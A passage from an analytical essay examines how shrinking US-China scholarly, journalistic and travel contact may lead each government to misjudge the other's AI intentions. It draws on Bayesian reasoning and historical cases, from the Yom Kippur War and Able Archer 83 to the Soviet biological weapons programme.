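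More recently, Carnegie China, a research centre, tracked where researchers who had papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, were working. 虎嗅网's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), another Chinese article, reports that 41% were in China a year later and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. Of the leading researchers who took their first degree in China, 69% now work there, up from 57%.

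A growing share of China's best researchers may therefore never work in an American laboratory, and American researchers will have fewer chances to get to know them. But the same article reports that Chinese graduates' share of leading AI researchers in the United States has risen by four percentage points in three years. American laboratories still employ many people who could help the government understand China, if the government trusts them enough to ask.

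Travel approval may also make contact less credible. If Beijing approves each trip, an American who meets a DeepSeek engineer in Singapore can't be sure whether the conversation is candid or manipulated, so even a sincere engineer may not be believed. This is an inference from the theory, and it applies equally to American researchers whose employers tell them what they may discuss with Chinese colleagues.

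### What fills the gap

When evidence is scarce, a government's conclusions depend more on what it believed at the start. Suppose two American officials see the data-centre build-up from the worked example. One initially put the chance that China was aggressive at 10%, and the other put it at 60%. Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 12.5% and 66%. The threshold for restraint was one third, so the first official still favours restraint and the second favours racing.

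If both officials receive a "defensive" report from the candid channel, their estimates fall to about 3% and 32.5%. They still disagree about China, but both favour restraint. Without the channel, American policy would depend on which of them held the job.

Real officials would probably adjust their beliefs less than this. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. He did not consider this stupid, since nobody can interpret a fact without some theory of what it means. But it lets an official treat almost anything as confirmation. For example, an official who distrusts China could conclude that it is confident of winning if it builds openly, and that it has something to hide if it builds in secret.

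Jervis listed other biases that can affect how governments judge a rival they see from a distance. Decision-makers tend to think other states are more hostile than they are, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. They also tend to see another government's actions as more centralised and coordinated than they are. An American might take a provincial official's subsidy for a data centre as part of a national plan, and a Chinese reader might take a report by one committee of the House of Representatives as settled American policy.

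Contact can correct the belief that everyone on the rival side holds the same views. In July 2023 Kennedy and 11 other American scholars met 17 Chinese scholars at Peking University. For most of them, it was the first face-to-face meeting with the other side in over three and a half years. They met again in Washington that October. Kennedy and a Chinese co-author recall as many differences of opinion within each group as between the two groups. People who had read only official statements would have had little reason to expect that. The scholars were volunteers with an interest in continuing scholarly exchange, so they may have been more open than most of their colleagues.

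People who don't know how a rival thinks may also resort to mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the rival thinks as their own side does. An American who believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will dominate the world may assume that China's leaders believe it too. A Chinese analyst used to a government that can direct companies may assume that Washington gives orders to American laboratories. Someone who has worked in the other country would be more likely to notice the assumption, but might still miss it, because a person can live abroad for years among people of a similar background.

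Public rhetoric also gains influence when private conversation declines. Politicians in both countries talk about each other mainly to please audiences at home, and a harsh speech may have more to do with an election or a promotion than with policy. Officials who know the speaker can discount it. Kennedy and Wang argue that reduced contact has created echo chambers in both countries, in which people mostly hear views they already share. Their evidence is what they saw and heard on their visits, which is good reason to suspect the effect but not enough to measure its size.

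How a government reads another state's intentions also depends on who does the judging. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) used archives and interviews to study how Britain assessed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from private meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies paid most attention to military capabilities, which they were well equipped to count.

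This finding is a problem for the view that student exchanges prevent wars. If leaders trust their own impressions and intelligence agencies count weapons, neither pays much attention to what students learn abroad. Even with less contact between the countries, Presidents Trump and Xi can still meet and satellites can still photograph buildings. Wider contact would then have to work indirectly, through the advisers who prepare a president for a summit or tell an agency what a build-up might be for.

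Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that losing this middle layer could leave a government with two poor ways to judge a rival's intentions. A president might come home from a friendly summit reassured while the intelligence agencies, looking at new data centres, grow more alarmed. Fewer people would be able to say which was closer to the truth. This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it for the United States and China.

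### Restrictions as evidence of hostility

Governments also read limits on contact as signals. When Washington announced the 90-day visas, China's foreign ministry called them discriminatory and said they violated the two governments' 2021 understanding on journalists. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026) also quotes the ministry as reserving the right to "reciprocal countermeasures".

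The dispute over journalist visas goes back to at least 2020, when the first Trump administration limited Chinese journalists to 90 days after China had expelled three *Wall Street Journal* reporters. The administration cited the treatment of American reporters. The Biden administration later allowed stays of up to a year. WVAX's *China warns of reciprocal countermeasures after US shortens foreign journalist visas* (2026), an Associated Press story, recounts this history and gives better vetting of visa holders as the official reason for the new limits. An official in either capital could describe their own side's actions as responses to the other's.

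China's travel limits got a similar reception abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) calls them an "escalation" meant to protect trade secrets. An aggressive government would want to keep its AI researchers at home, but so would a defensive one that feared losing them to American employers. The limits are therefore weak evidence of intentions, like the data centres in the worked example. They could still move a nervous government past its threshold, and they make it less likely to hear a more reassuring explanation.

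Public complaints about hostility are well documented in Beijing and easy to find in Washington, but it is less certain that leaders privately believe them. A government might denounce a visa rule it considers a minor nuisance in the hope of getting it changed. But Kennedy reports that scholars from both countries saw the "securitization of everything", the habit of treating every tie as a security matter, as the main obstacle to exchange. Officials who think this way have reason to see the other side's restrictions as a threat and their own as a sensible precaution.

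### When both sides lose sight of each other

In practice, each government has to judge how the other is judging it. In the worked example, a defensive rival always showed restraint, but such a rival might instead misread the United States and race out of fear. American restraint would then make sense only if the chance that the rival is defensive, multiplied by the chance that it has not misread the United States, was at least two thirds.

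With the starting estimate of a 30% chance of aggression, the United States could tolerate only about a 5% chance of being misread:

0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67

After the reassuring report from a candid channel, which cut the chance of aggression to about 12%, it could tolerate about 24%:

0.88 × 0.76 ≈ 0.67

A well-informed United States should therefore still race if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-four chance that a peaceful China has misunderstood it. Better American knowledge of China won't solve this problem by itself, because China also has to understand the United States, and the United States has to know that it does. So an American official who wants to reduce the risk of a race might want more Chinese scholars in Washington, even though their reports go to Beijing.

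Restrictions on contact tend to reduce both countries' understanding of each other at once. If China expels an American reporter and the United States then shortens Chinese reporters' visas, both governments lose a source of information within months. If China stops an engineer from attending a conference in San Francisco, the Americans there learn less about China and the engineer learns less about them. The two governments then become more suspicious at the same time, so neither is well placed to calm the other.

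Kennedy and Wang call the result a vicious cycle, in which less contact feeds distrust and distrust leads to further cuts. Each link is plausible, and some are documented, such as the tit-for-tat over journalists, but nobody has shown that the cycle sustains itself. Tariffs, export controls and the dispute over Taiwan could have pushed the two countries apart even if every student and reporter had stayed.

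The cycle can also stop. The 2020 limits on journalists gave way to an understanding in 2021, and according to the CSIS project, the United States and China have avoided cutting scholarly ties completely. But some of the damage takes longer to repair than to cause. Washington can lengthen a journalist's visa with a new rule, while a student who starts learning Chinese in 2026 will probably not be advising a president before the 2040s.

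## What happened when governments misread plans for war?

The effects of lost contact are easier to study in past crises than in current relations, because inquiries, released documents and retired officials have since revealed much of what each side saw and believed. Governments watched an army gather in 1973 and 2022 and doubted it would attack, while in 1983 and 2020 a government apparently feared an attack that nobody was planning.

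### Israel and the Egyptian exercise, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. The Israelis had been watching both armies gather. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, the size of the forces along the front lines was unprecedented. Yet on 5 October the army's Intelligence Branch rated the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low".

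The commission blamed a theory known as "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not yet have that air power, so neither country seemed likely to attack.

The theory had a reasonable basis. It drew partly on Egyptian documents from Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli spy who was a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, and it seems to have described Egyptian thinking fairly well until late 1972. President Sadat then decided on a limited war. He expected that if Egyptian troops could cross the Suez Canal and hold some of the far bank, he could bargain for the rest of the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Israeli analysts kept asking whether Egypt could win a war, although Sadat no longer thought he needed to win one.

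Some junior officers interpreted the signs correctly. On 1 and 3 October 1973, a lieutenant in the Southern Command gave his superior papers that pointed to Egyptian war preparations, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that Military Intelligence reprimanded another officer for warning that Syria would attack. On the afternoon of 5 October, a report arrived that Soviet diplomats and their families were going home. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes this report as a point of contention between the commission and the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. Analysts explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. They also remembered that Israel had gone on alert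 that May for an attack that did not happen.

A low starting estimate doesn't fully explain the failure. Suppose an analyst begins with a 5% chance of war and then receives three independent warnings, each four times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 17%, then 46%, then 77%. It stays at 5% only if the analyst considers every warning just as likely during an exercise as before a war, which is roughly how the Intelligence Branch treated them. The real warnings were not fully independent, because a large exercise would produce several of them at once, which also made it good cover for an attack.

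The mistaken estimate did so much damage because the army had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone. Commanders had not made one because Israel relied on reservists, and Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough notice to call them up. The commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, and an extensive one on 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

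Israel had no diplomatic relations with Egypt or Syria, but it had contact with people who knew about their plans. King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September and warned her that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Late on 5 October, Marwan told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Zeira passed on the warning at about 4:30 a.m., and Meir ordered full mobilisation. The attack was expected at 6 p.m. but began at 2 p.m. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been working for Egypt all along, and Israelis still disagree about whether he was.

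Ordinary contact with Egyptians might have made matters worse. Two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Almost any of them could have sincerely told an Israeli that the army was on an exercise, since honest people who don't know the plan can only repeat the cover story. The candid channel in the worked example helped because its scientists knew what their government was building.

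More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers and several times as many Egyptians and Syrians died in the war, though an earlier warning would not have saved them all. The commission recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff. It also criticised a system in which only the Intelligence Branch assessed intelligence, so ministers never saw a competing view.

### Able Archer, 1983

In 1981 the Soviet Union began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later described instructions to watch for lights burning late in government offices and for changes in the price of blood. A country expecting war would need more blood, but British donors were not paid for it. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues were sceptical of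 the theory, yet reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to worry in 1983. President Reagan called their country an "evil empire" and announced a plan for missile defence. American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

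Soviet forces raised their alert levels and halted flights during the exercise, according to American findings described in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, learned of unusual activity in Eastern Europe and advised against raising the American alert in response. His advice may have prevented escalation, although he did not then know how frightened the Soviets might be. In January 1989, shortly before retiring, he sent senior intelligence officials a letter complaining that they had never dealt properly with the episode. The letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to investigate, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”*.

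The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. Its top-secret report of February 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. A summary by one of its authors, which the National Security Archive published, attributes the war scare to Soviet leaders' genuine belief that the Americans were planning a first strike.

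The CIA had thought otherwise at the time. In December 1983 its analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war but did not itself expect a military confrontation soon. A CIA review in 1984 also played down the danger. Moscow had a motive to exaggerate, because frightened voters in Western Europe might have refused the new missiles.

Historians still disagree about whether the danger was real. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the board's report released, calls the report the strongest evidence to date that it was. Simon Miles, a historian who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth. He says RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983, and that Soviet and allied intelligence services followed the exercise without believing that an attack was coming. The board had better access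 to American secrets than any historian, but it interviewed only American and British officials, who could describe the Soviet alert at first hand but not what Soviet leaders thought it was for.

There is fairly good evidence of a general Soviet fear of a first strike, but much weaker evidence that Able Archer nearly caused a war, because forces often raise their readiness when a rival holds a large exercise nearby, and the Soviet alert ended when the exercise did. Even on this cautious reading, most American analysts failed to recognise a real fear.

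The two governments had plenty of formal contact. Each had an embassy in the other's capital, a hotline connected them, and their negotiators were meeting in Geneva until the Soviets walked out later that November. But few Soviet officials would have told an American that their leaders were afraid. Much of the best evidence came from spies instead. Gordievsky reported the fear to Britain, which passed the information to Washington. In the other direction, Rainer Rupp, an East German agent inside NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack. If so, Rupp may have helped in the way Jervis thought Soviet spies could.

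On 18 November 1983, before Gordievsky's reports of early 1984, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. He gave a conciliatory speech two months later, but relations remained poor for at least another year.

### The calls to Beijing, 2020 and 2021

In the autumn of 2020 some American officials believed that China feared an attack. Chinese media were speculating that President Trump might start a fight to win re-election, and American news reports had described a plan for drone strikes on Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea. A source quoted in Axios's *Mark Milley's crisis* said the Chinese were probably getting "bad intelligence", partly from poor sources and partly from conspiracy theories about the election.

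Chinese analysts already struggled to tell which American statements mattered, and both countries had made it harder to ask for clarification. In July 2020, the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, and China closed the American one in Chengdu.

Defence Secretary Mark Esper had a civilian official pass a reassuring message to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, according to Good Morning America. On 28 and 29 October the two militaries held a video meeting on crisis communication. As it was ending, China's defence ministry announced that Esper had denied the drone story and said the United States had no intention of creating a military crisis. According to *China, US hold military talks for crisis communication; ‘October Surprise’ a rumor* in the state-run Global Times, the denial came through both military and diplomatic channels.

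On 30 October General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that Esper had directed him to call and that eight people sat in, according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021). The two generals had already spoken in December 2019 and April 2020, according to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021).

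Milley told a House committee that he had assured Li there would be no attack, and had added that if tensions built up, "I'll probably give you a call", as Schogol reports in *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials* (2021). Some Republicans saw this as a promise to warn an enemy, which Milley denied he would ever do. Milley could have given the same reassurance even if an attack were planned, but Li had some reason to believe him because they had known each other for about five years and Esper had already sent a similar message.

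Beijing's fears seem to have continued after the call, according to an unnamed Chinese military source in the South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*. On 9 November Trump dismissed Esper, whom Chinese officers reportedly considered reliable. The chief of intelligence for American forces in the Pacific then made an unannounced visit to Taiwan, and Taiwanese media reported that two more senior Americans planned to visit.

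The source says Chinese officers wanted to know whether the visit meant that people in the Pentagon supported a plan by Trump to provoke them. They took their concerns to American military attachés in Beijing and sent a messenger to the consulate in Hong Kong. On 31 December they asked for another call with Milley, which took place on 8 January, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Milley again told Li that no attack was coming.

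Beijing could see American ships and bombers, but it did not know who was making decisions in Washington. Contact was useful because satellites could not have answered that question. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2021) records that, at the same time, the Chinese military declined talks on naval and air safety planned for mid-December and postponed a policy dialogue indefinitely. It may have valued one trusted contact more than frequent meetings.

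Officials disagree about how frightened Beijing was. The Washington Times (2021) reports that several senior Trump officials, including the director of national intelligence and the secretary of state, said they had seen no intelligence that China feared an attack. Milley told Congress that there was a good deal of such intelligence and that it had appeared in the president's daily intelligence briefing. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the intelligence remains secret. A former naval intelligence officer quoted by the newspaper found no evidence of this fear in the standard warning signs. The newspaper also notes that Milley's timeline relied partly on Chinese state media, which may have been trying to influence people like him.

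The Pentagon's 2021 report supports Milley's general account. Griffing's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War* notes that the report's fact sheet links the speculation in Chinese media to a large military drill, higher readiness and additional deployments. But an army might take those steps as a precaution even if its leaders thought an attack unlikely.

It is also unclear what ended the scare. American intelligence confirmed on 30 January 2021 that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness. By then Milley had made his second call, the two senior Americans' visits to Taiwan had been cancelled, and Joe Biden had been president for ten days. Any of these could have calmed Beijing. The cancelled visits were probably better evidence of American intentions than the calls, because a government trying to provoke a war would have had more reason to go ahead with the visits.

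### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

The public could follow Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine through commercial satellite photographs of the troops and online videos of passing military trains. American officials reported in December 2021 that Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could deploy as many as 175,000 (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, 2024). Estonia's foreign intelligence service later estimated that more than 150,000 had assembled, and warned that once they were ready, Russia would need only a political decision to invade.

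The American and British governments were increasingly sure that President Putin would order an invasion of Ukraine. Some of their evidence was public. Units that had come to Belarus for an exercise stayed there along with their ammunition, and medical supplies, including blood, moved towards the border. Blood spoils within weeks, so a government that only wanted to frighten its neighbour would have less reason to send it. According to US officials, American intelligence had also penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained unusually detailed plans.

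In November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns, a former ambassador to Russia, to Moscow. The White House wanted the visit known, as a warning that it could see what Russia was doing, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Burns and the American ambassador met Nikolai Patrushev, a close adviser to Putin. Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, but Burns took his manner to mean that the Russian army could do as it liked (Geopolitic.ro, 2023). Burns also spoke by phone with Putin, who was in Sochi with few people around him. Putin did not deny the charge and told Burns that Ukraine was not a real country, according to RealClearHistory's *How West Botched Putin's March to War in Ukraine* (2022).

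Accounts of what Burns concluded differ. Geopolitic.ro reports that the two Americans told Biden that Moscow had made up its mind. Espreso, summarising the *Washington Post*, says Burns thought Putin had not yet made an irreversible decision but came home more worried. Biden's national security adviser said in December that Putin had not decided, which fits the second account better. Burns had learned how strongly Putin felt about Ukraine, but a leader bluffing to win concessions might also have listed grievances and refused to deny anything. Burns probably learned as much as he did from the visit because he already had the stolen plans and was listening for signs that Putin meant to carry them out.

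President Emmanuel Macron of France had more contact with Putin than most Western leaders. They spoke repeatedly that winter, including for more than five hours in the Kremlin on 7 February. Macron noticed that Putin had become more rigid and isolated since their meeting in 2019, which was potentially important. But Macron also said that Putin had assured him Russia would not escalate. On 20 February Putin agreed in principle to a summit with Biden. He recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent the next day, and invaded on 24 February.

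Macron had good reason to keep talking to Putin even if an invasion was likely, since he had little to lose and success would have prevented a war. He may therefore have kept talking without believing Putin. Still, the talks show that a leader can spend hours with another and not learn his plans.

French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely, but thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror-imaging. Yet the French estimated the cost more accurately than many people who predicted the invasion. By August 2023 American officials put Russian losses at about 300,000 dead and wounded. Washington and London had been right about Russia's intentions but had underestimated Ukraine's ability to resist.

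Past American mistakes also made the warnings less convincing. French and German officials remembered American certainty about Iraq's weapons, and some recalled how badly Washington had overestimated the Afghan government a few months earlier, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), which quotes a press account. The Americans then named several possible dates for an attack, and those dates passed without one. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began. Security sources told *Der Spiegel* that special forces had to get him out.

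Many Ukrainian leaders doubted the warnings too, and complained that the Americans had not shared enough detail to act on. President Zelensky also had reason to sound calmer than he was, because panic would have damaged the economy and driven people abroad. But Gustafson and colleagues find that his administration believed until the last moment that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade, and that Ukraine misjudged where the attack would come from. Ukraine ordered a general mobilisation only after the invasion had started, and it lost much of the south within days.

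Russia's misreading of Ukraine was the most damaging of all. In October 2021, Western intelligence officials judged that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Few governments have had more ways to learn about a neighbour. Many Ukrainians spoke Russian, millions of families had relatives on both sides of the border, and Russian agents had worked in Ukraine for decades. Gustafson and colleagues say that Russia began with significant intelligence advantages it failed to use fully, and that intelligence failures reinforced its self-deception.

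Putin believed Ukraine was not a real country, which made it hard for him to imagine strong resistance. Officials who knew better had little reason to tell him. He also hid the plan from most of his government and even from his own troops, which made it harder for foreigners to discover but prevented people who knew Ukraine from pointing out the plan's flaws.

### Missing contact or fixed belief?

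Before the surprises of 1973 and 2022, the Israelis and the French had each formed a view of what a sensible enemy would do and used it to explain away the evidence. Missing contact was not the main cause of either surprise, since the Israelis had a king's warning and a well-placed spy, and the French president had met Putin in person. Russia made the same kind of mistake about Ukraine, despite having far wider contact.

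The case that a lack of contact contributed to the misreading is stronger for 1983 and 2020. In 1983 the Americans lacked candid conversations with people who knew what Soviet leaders feared. Better contact might have helped them more than Moscow, since RYAN was built to find evidence for a fear its organisers already held. In 2020 China was unsure who was in charge in Washington, and its officers looked for someone who could tell them. If Milley's account is right, contact helped more clearly here than in the other three cases, although other events could also explain why China's fear faded.

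Signaling theory helps explain the difference. A government planning an attack will lie through any channel it controls and tell as few of its own people as possible. A government with no such plan usually wants its rival to know that, but the rival has to believe it, so a general's long acquaintance with his counterpart may have mattered more than what he said. Contact is therefore more likely to ease a mistaken fear of attack than to reveal a secret plan for one.

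Spies supplied most of the information that corrected these errors. Marwan gave the final warning in 1973, Gordievsky reported the Soviet fear, and American penetration of the Russian leadership gave Washington its confidence in 2022. A fall in student exchanges or academic visits would not have directly cut off any of these sources. But people who know a country are better at judging whether a spy's report about it is plausible. The KGB in 1981 and the Americans in 2022 both treated blood supplies as a sign of war. The Americans understood what they were seeing, but the KGB was watching for a change in the price paid to British blood donors, who were unpaid.

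Four famous crises can't show how often contact prevents a misreading. Inquiries cover disasters and near-disasters, so they leave out misunderstandings that two attachés cleared up in conversation. Contact may therefore have helped more often than the record suggests. But the record also leaves out friendly conversations that misled a government without doing noticeable damage.

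## What happened when governments misread secret weapons programmes?

A secret weapons programme can run for decades in ordinary-looking laboratories, whereas an army on a border usually attacks or withdraws within weeks or months. A rival has to work out whether the programme exists, how far it has got and what it is for. Governments ask much the same questions about AI.

### The German atomic bomb

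Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. They published the result in January, and physicists in Copenhagen, Paris and New York confirmed it within weeks. Many of these scientists had trained together. In the summer of 1939 Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, toured American universities, turned down offers to stay, and sailed home shortly before the war.

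After that, physicists in Britain and America knew who the German experts were but very little about their work. They had also begun to hide their own work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been urging colleagues since early 1939 to keep fission results out of the journals, and during 1940 most Americans in the field agreed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that rated Szilard's success as limited or ambiguous at best. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known Americans had stopped writing about fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

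The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. Germany had Hahn and Heisenberg, it controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and its army had started a research programme in 1939. Losing the race could have meant losing the war. The Allies were like the government in the worked example that valued restraining alone at −10, so they would have had reason to go ahead with their own bomb even if they had put the chance of a German one at only 10%.

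In September 1941 Heisenberg went to occupied Copenhagen to see Niels Bohr, his old mentor and friend. According to The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg undoubtedly told him that atomic bombs were possible, that Germany had a programme, and that such weapons might settle the war if it lasted long enough. Bohr came away angry, and people still argue about why Heisenberg told him. He may have wanted to find out what the Allies were doing or, as he later suggested, to explore whether physicists on both sides could hold back.

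Bohr's family released eleven documents about his 1941 meeting with Heisenberg in 2002 to head off misunderstandings (Aaserud, 2002, *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*). Physics World reports that, in Bohr's version, Heisenberg urged the Danes to cooperate with Germany because it was bound to win. Aaserud, who ran the Bohr archive, warned that Bohr wrote all of this at least sixteen years after the meeting. Bohr found out about the Allied bomb project only in 1943, after his escape to Britain.

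Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr were unusually well placed to understand each other, yet their conversation in September 1941 left Heisenberg's purpose in doubt. A clearer conversation might not have reassured anyone, because an honest German answer at the time would have been that the work was under way and that a bomb looked possible.

In 1942, the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The Allies could have learned a great deal from candid contact with Germans at that point. But few Germans knew of the decision, and the Allies would have had reason to doubt any report of it, because a Germany racing for a bomb would have wanted them to hear the same thing. British intelligence had inferred by early 1944 that there was no large German programme, but the Americans wanted stronger proof.

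General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. It captured most of the leading German scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers at Strasbourg that he later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The papers were convincing partly because German scientists had written them for one another, not expecting an American to read them.

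By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and was eight months from its first test. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after the mistake about Germany had been corrected. Whether the project was a miscalculation depends on what one thinks of the bomb and its use, but the fear that helped start it was reasonable in 1941 and out of date by 1943.

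### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the two superpowers had removed on-site verification from the British draft of the treaty. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

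The Soviet bioweapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Many worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made real medicines and veterinary products. Recruits often began with what looked like ordinary research. At the next level of clearance, they were told that they were defending the country against an American weapons programme. Only those cleared to the level above that learned that their own work was offensive.

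Many of them believed the claim about the Americans. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988, recalls in *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). They noticed that the US Army had kept a medical research unit at Fort Detrick, the old weapons centre in Maryland, and employed former weapons scientists there. They also read American press reports in which critics accused the CIA of keeping germ weapons.

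The Soviet health minister's visit to Fort Detrick in August 1972, while the Americans were turning part of it into a cancer laboratory, did little to ease Soviet suspicions. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the building still looked much as the army had left it, and that the minister complained the tour was superficial. Zilinskas also describes a US Army journal's lead article on "ethnic weapons" from 1970. A Soviet military journal was unlikely to print such a piece without official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed that the American article had been approved too.

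The United States also gave Moscow false evidence. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

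Leitenberg calls the deception "incomprehensibly foolish", but concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to break the treaty. In their 2012 history of the programme, he and Zilinskas had allowed that the deception might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Both views could be right, since a false report might harden the views of people inside the programme without changing the minds of those who ordered it. The surviving Soviet documents never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are poor evidence about 1971.

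Zilinskas gives a less innocent explanation for the decision. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. He apparently argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering for weapons, and reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped such arguments. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and only one concerns supposed American work on germ weapons. He thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended.

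If Zilinskas is right, scientists in the laboratories really believed in an American threat, while people higher up needed one to justify their budgets. More American openness might have changed Alibek's mind years earlier, but it would have done much less to persuade his superiors.

The West made the opposite mistake. In 1969 the CIA thought that political considerations would weigh heavily against a Soviet first use of biological weapons, but Soviet doctrine provided for using them in a total war. *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014) calls the years from 1972 to 1989 a time of "nuclear blindness". Davis, who worked on biological threats for British defence intelligence, says that almost nobody in Western government could take a non-nuclear threat seriously. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Contact between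 scientists did not expose the Soviet programme either, even though American academicians discussed biological weapons in October 1986 at a Moscow institute that was secretly part of it (National Academy of Sciences, 1986; Zilinskas).

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, changed the Western view when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised it with Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Although the Cold War was ending and relations were unusually warm, Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg finds proof in Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew about it.

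*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Kremlin papers to show how Soviet officials prepared their answers about biological weapons. When the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information about Sverdlovsk, the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before. In May 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter privately with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who said he didn't think it could be so. Shevardnadze's notes for their August meeting included "We have no biological weapons".

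### Looking inside each other's laboratories

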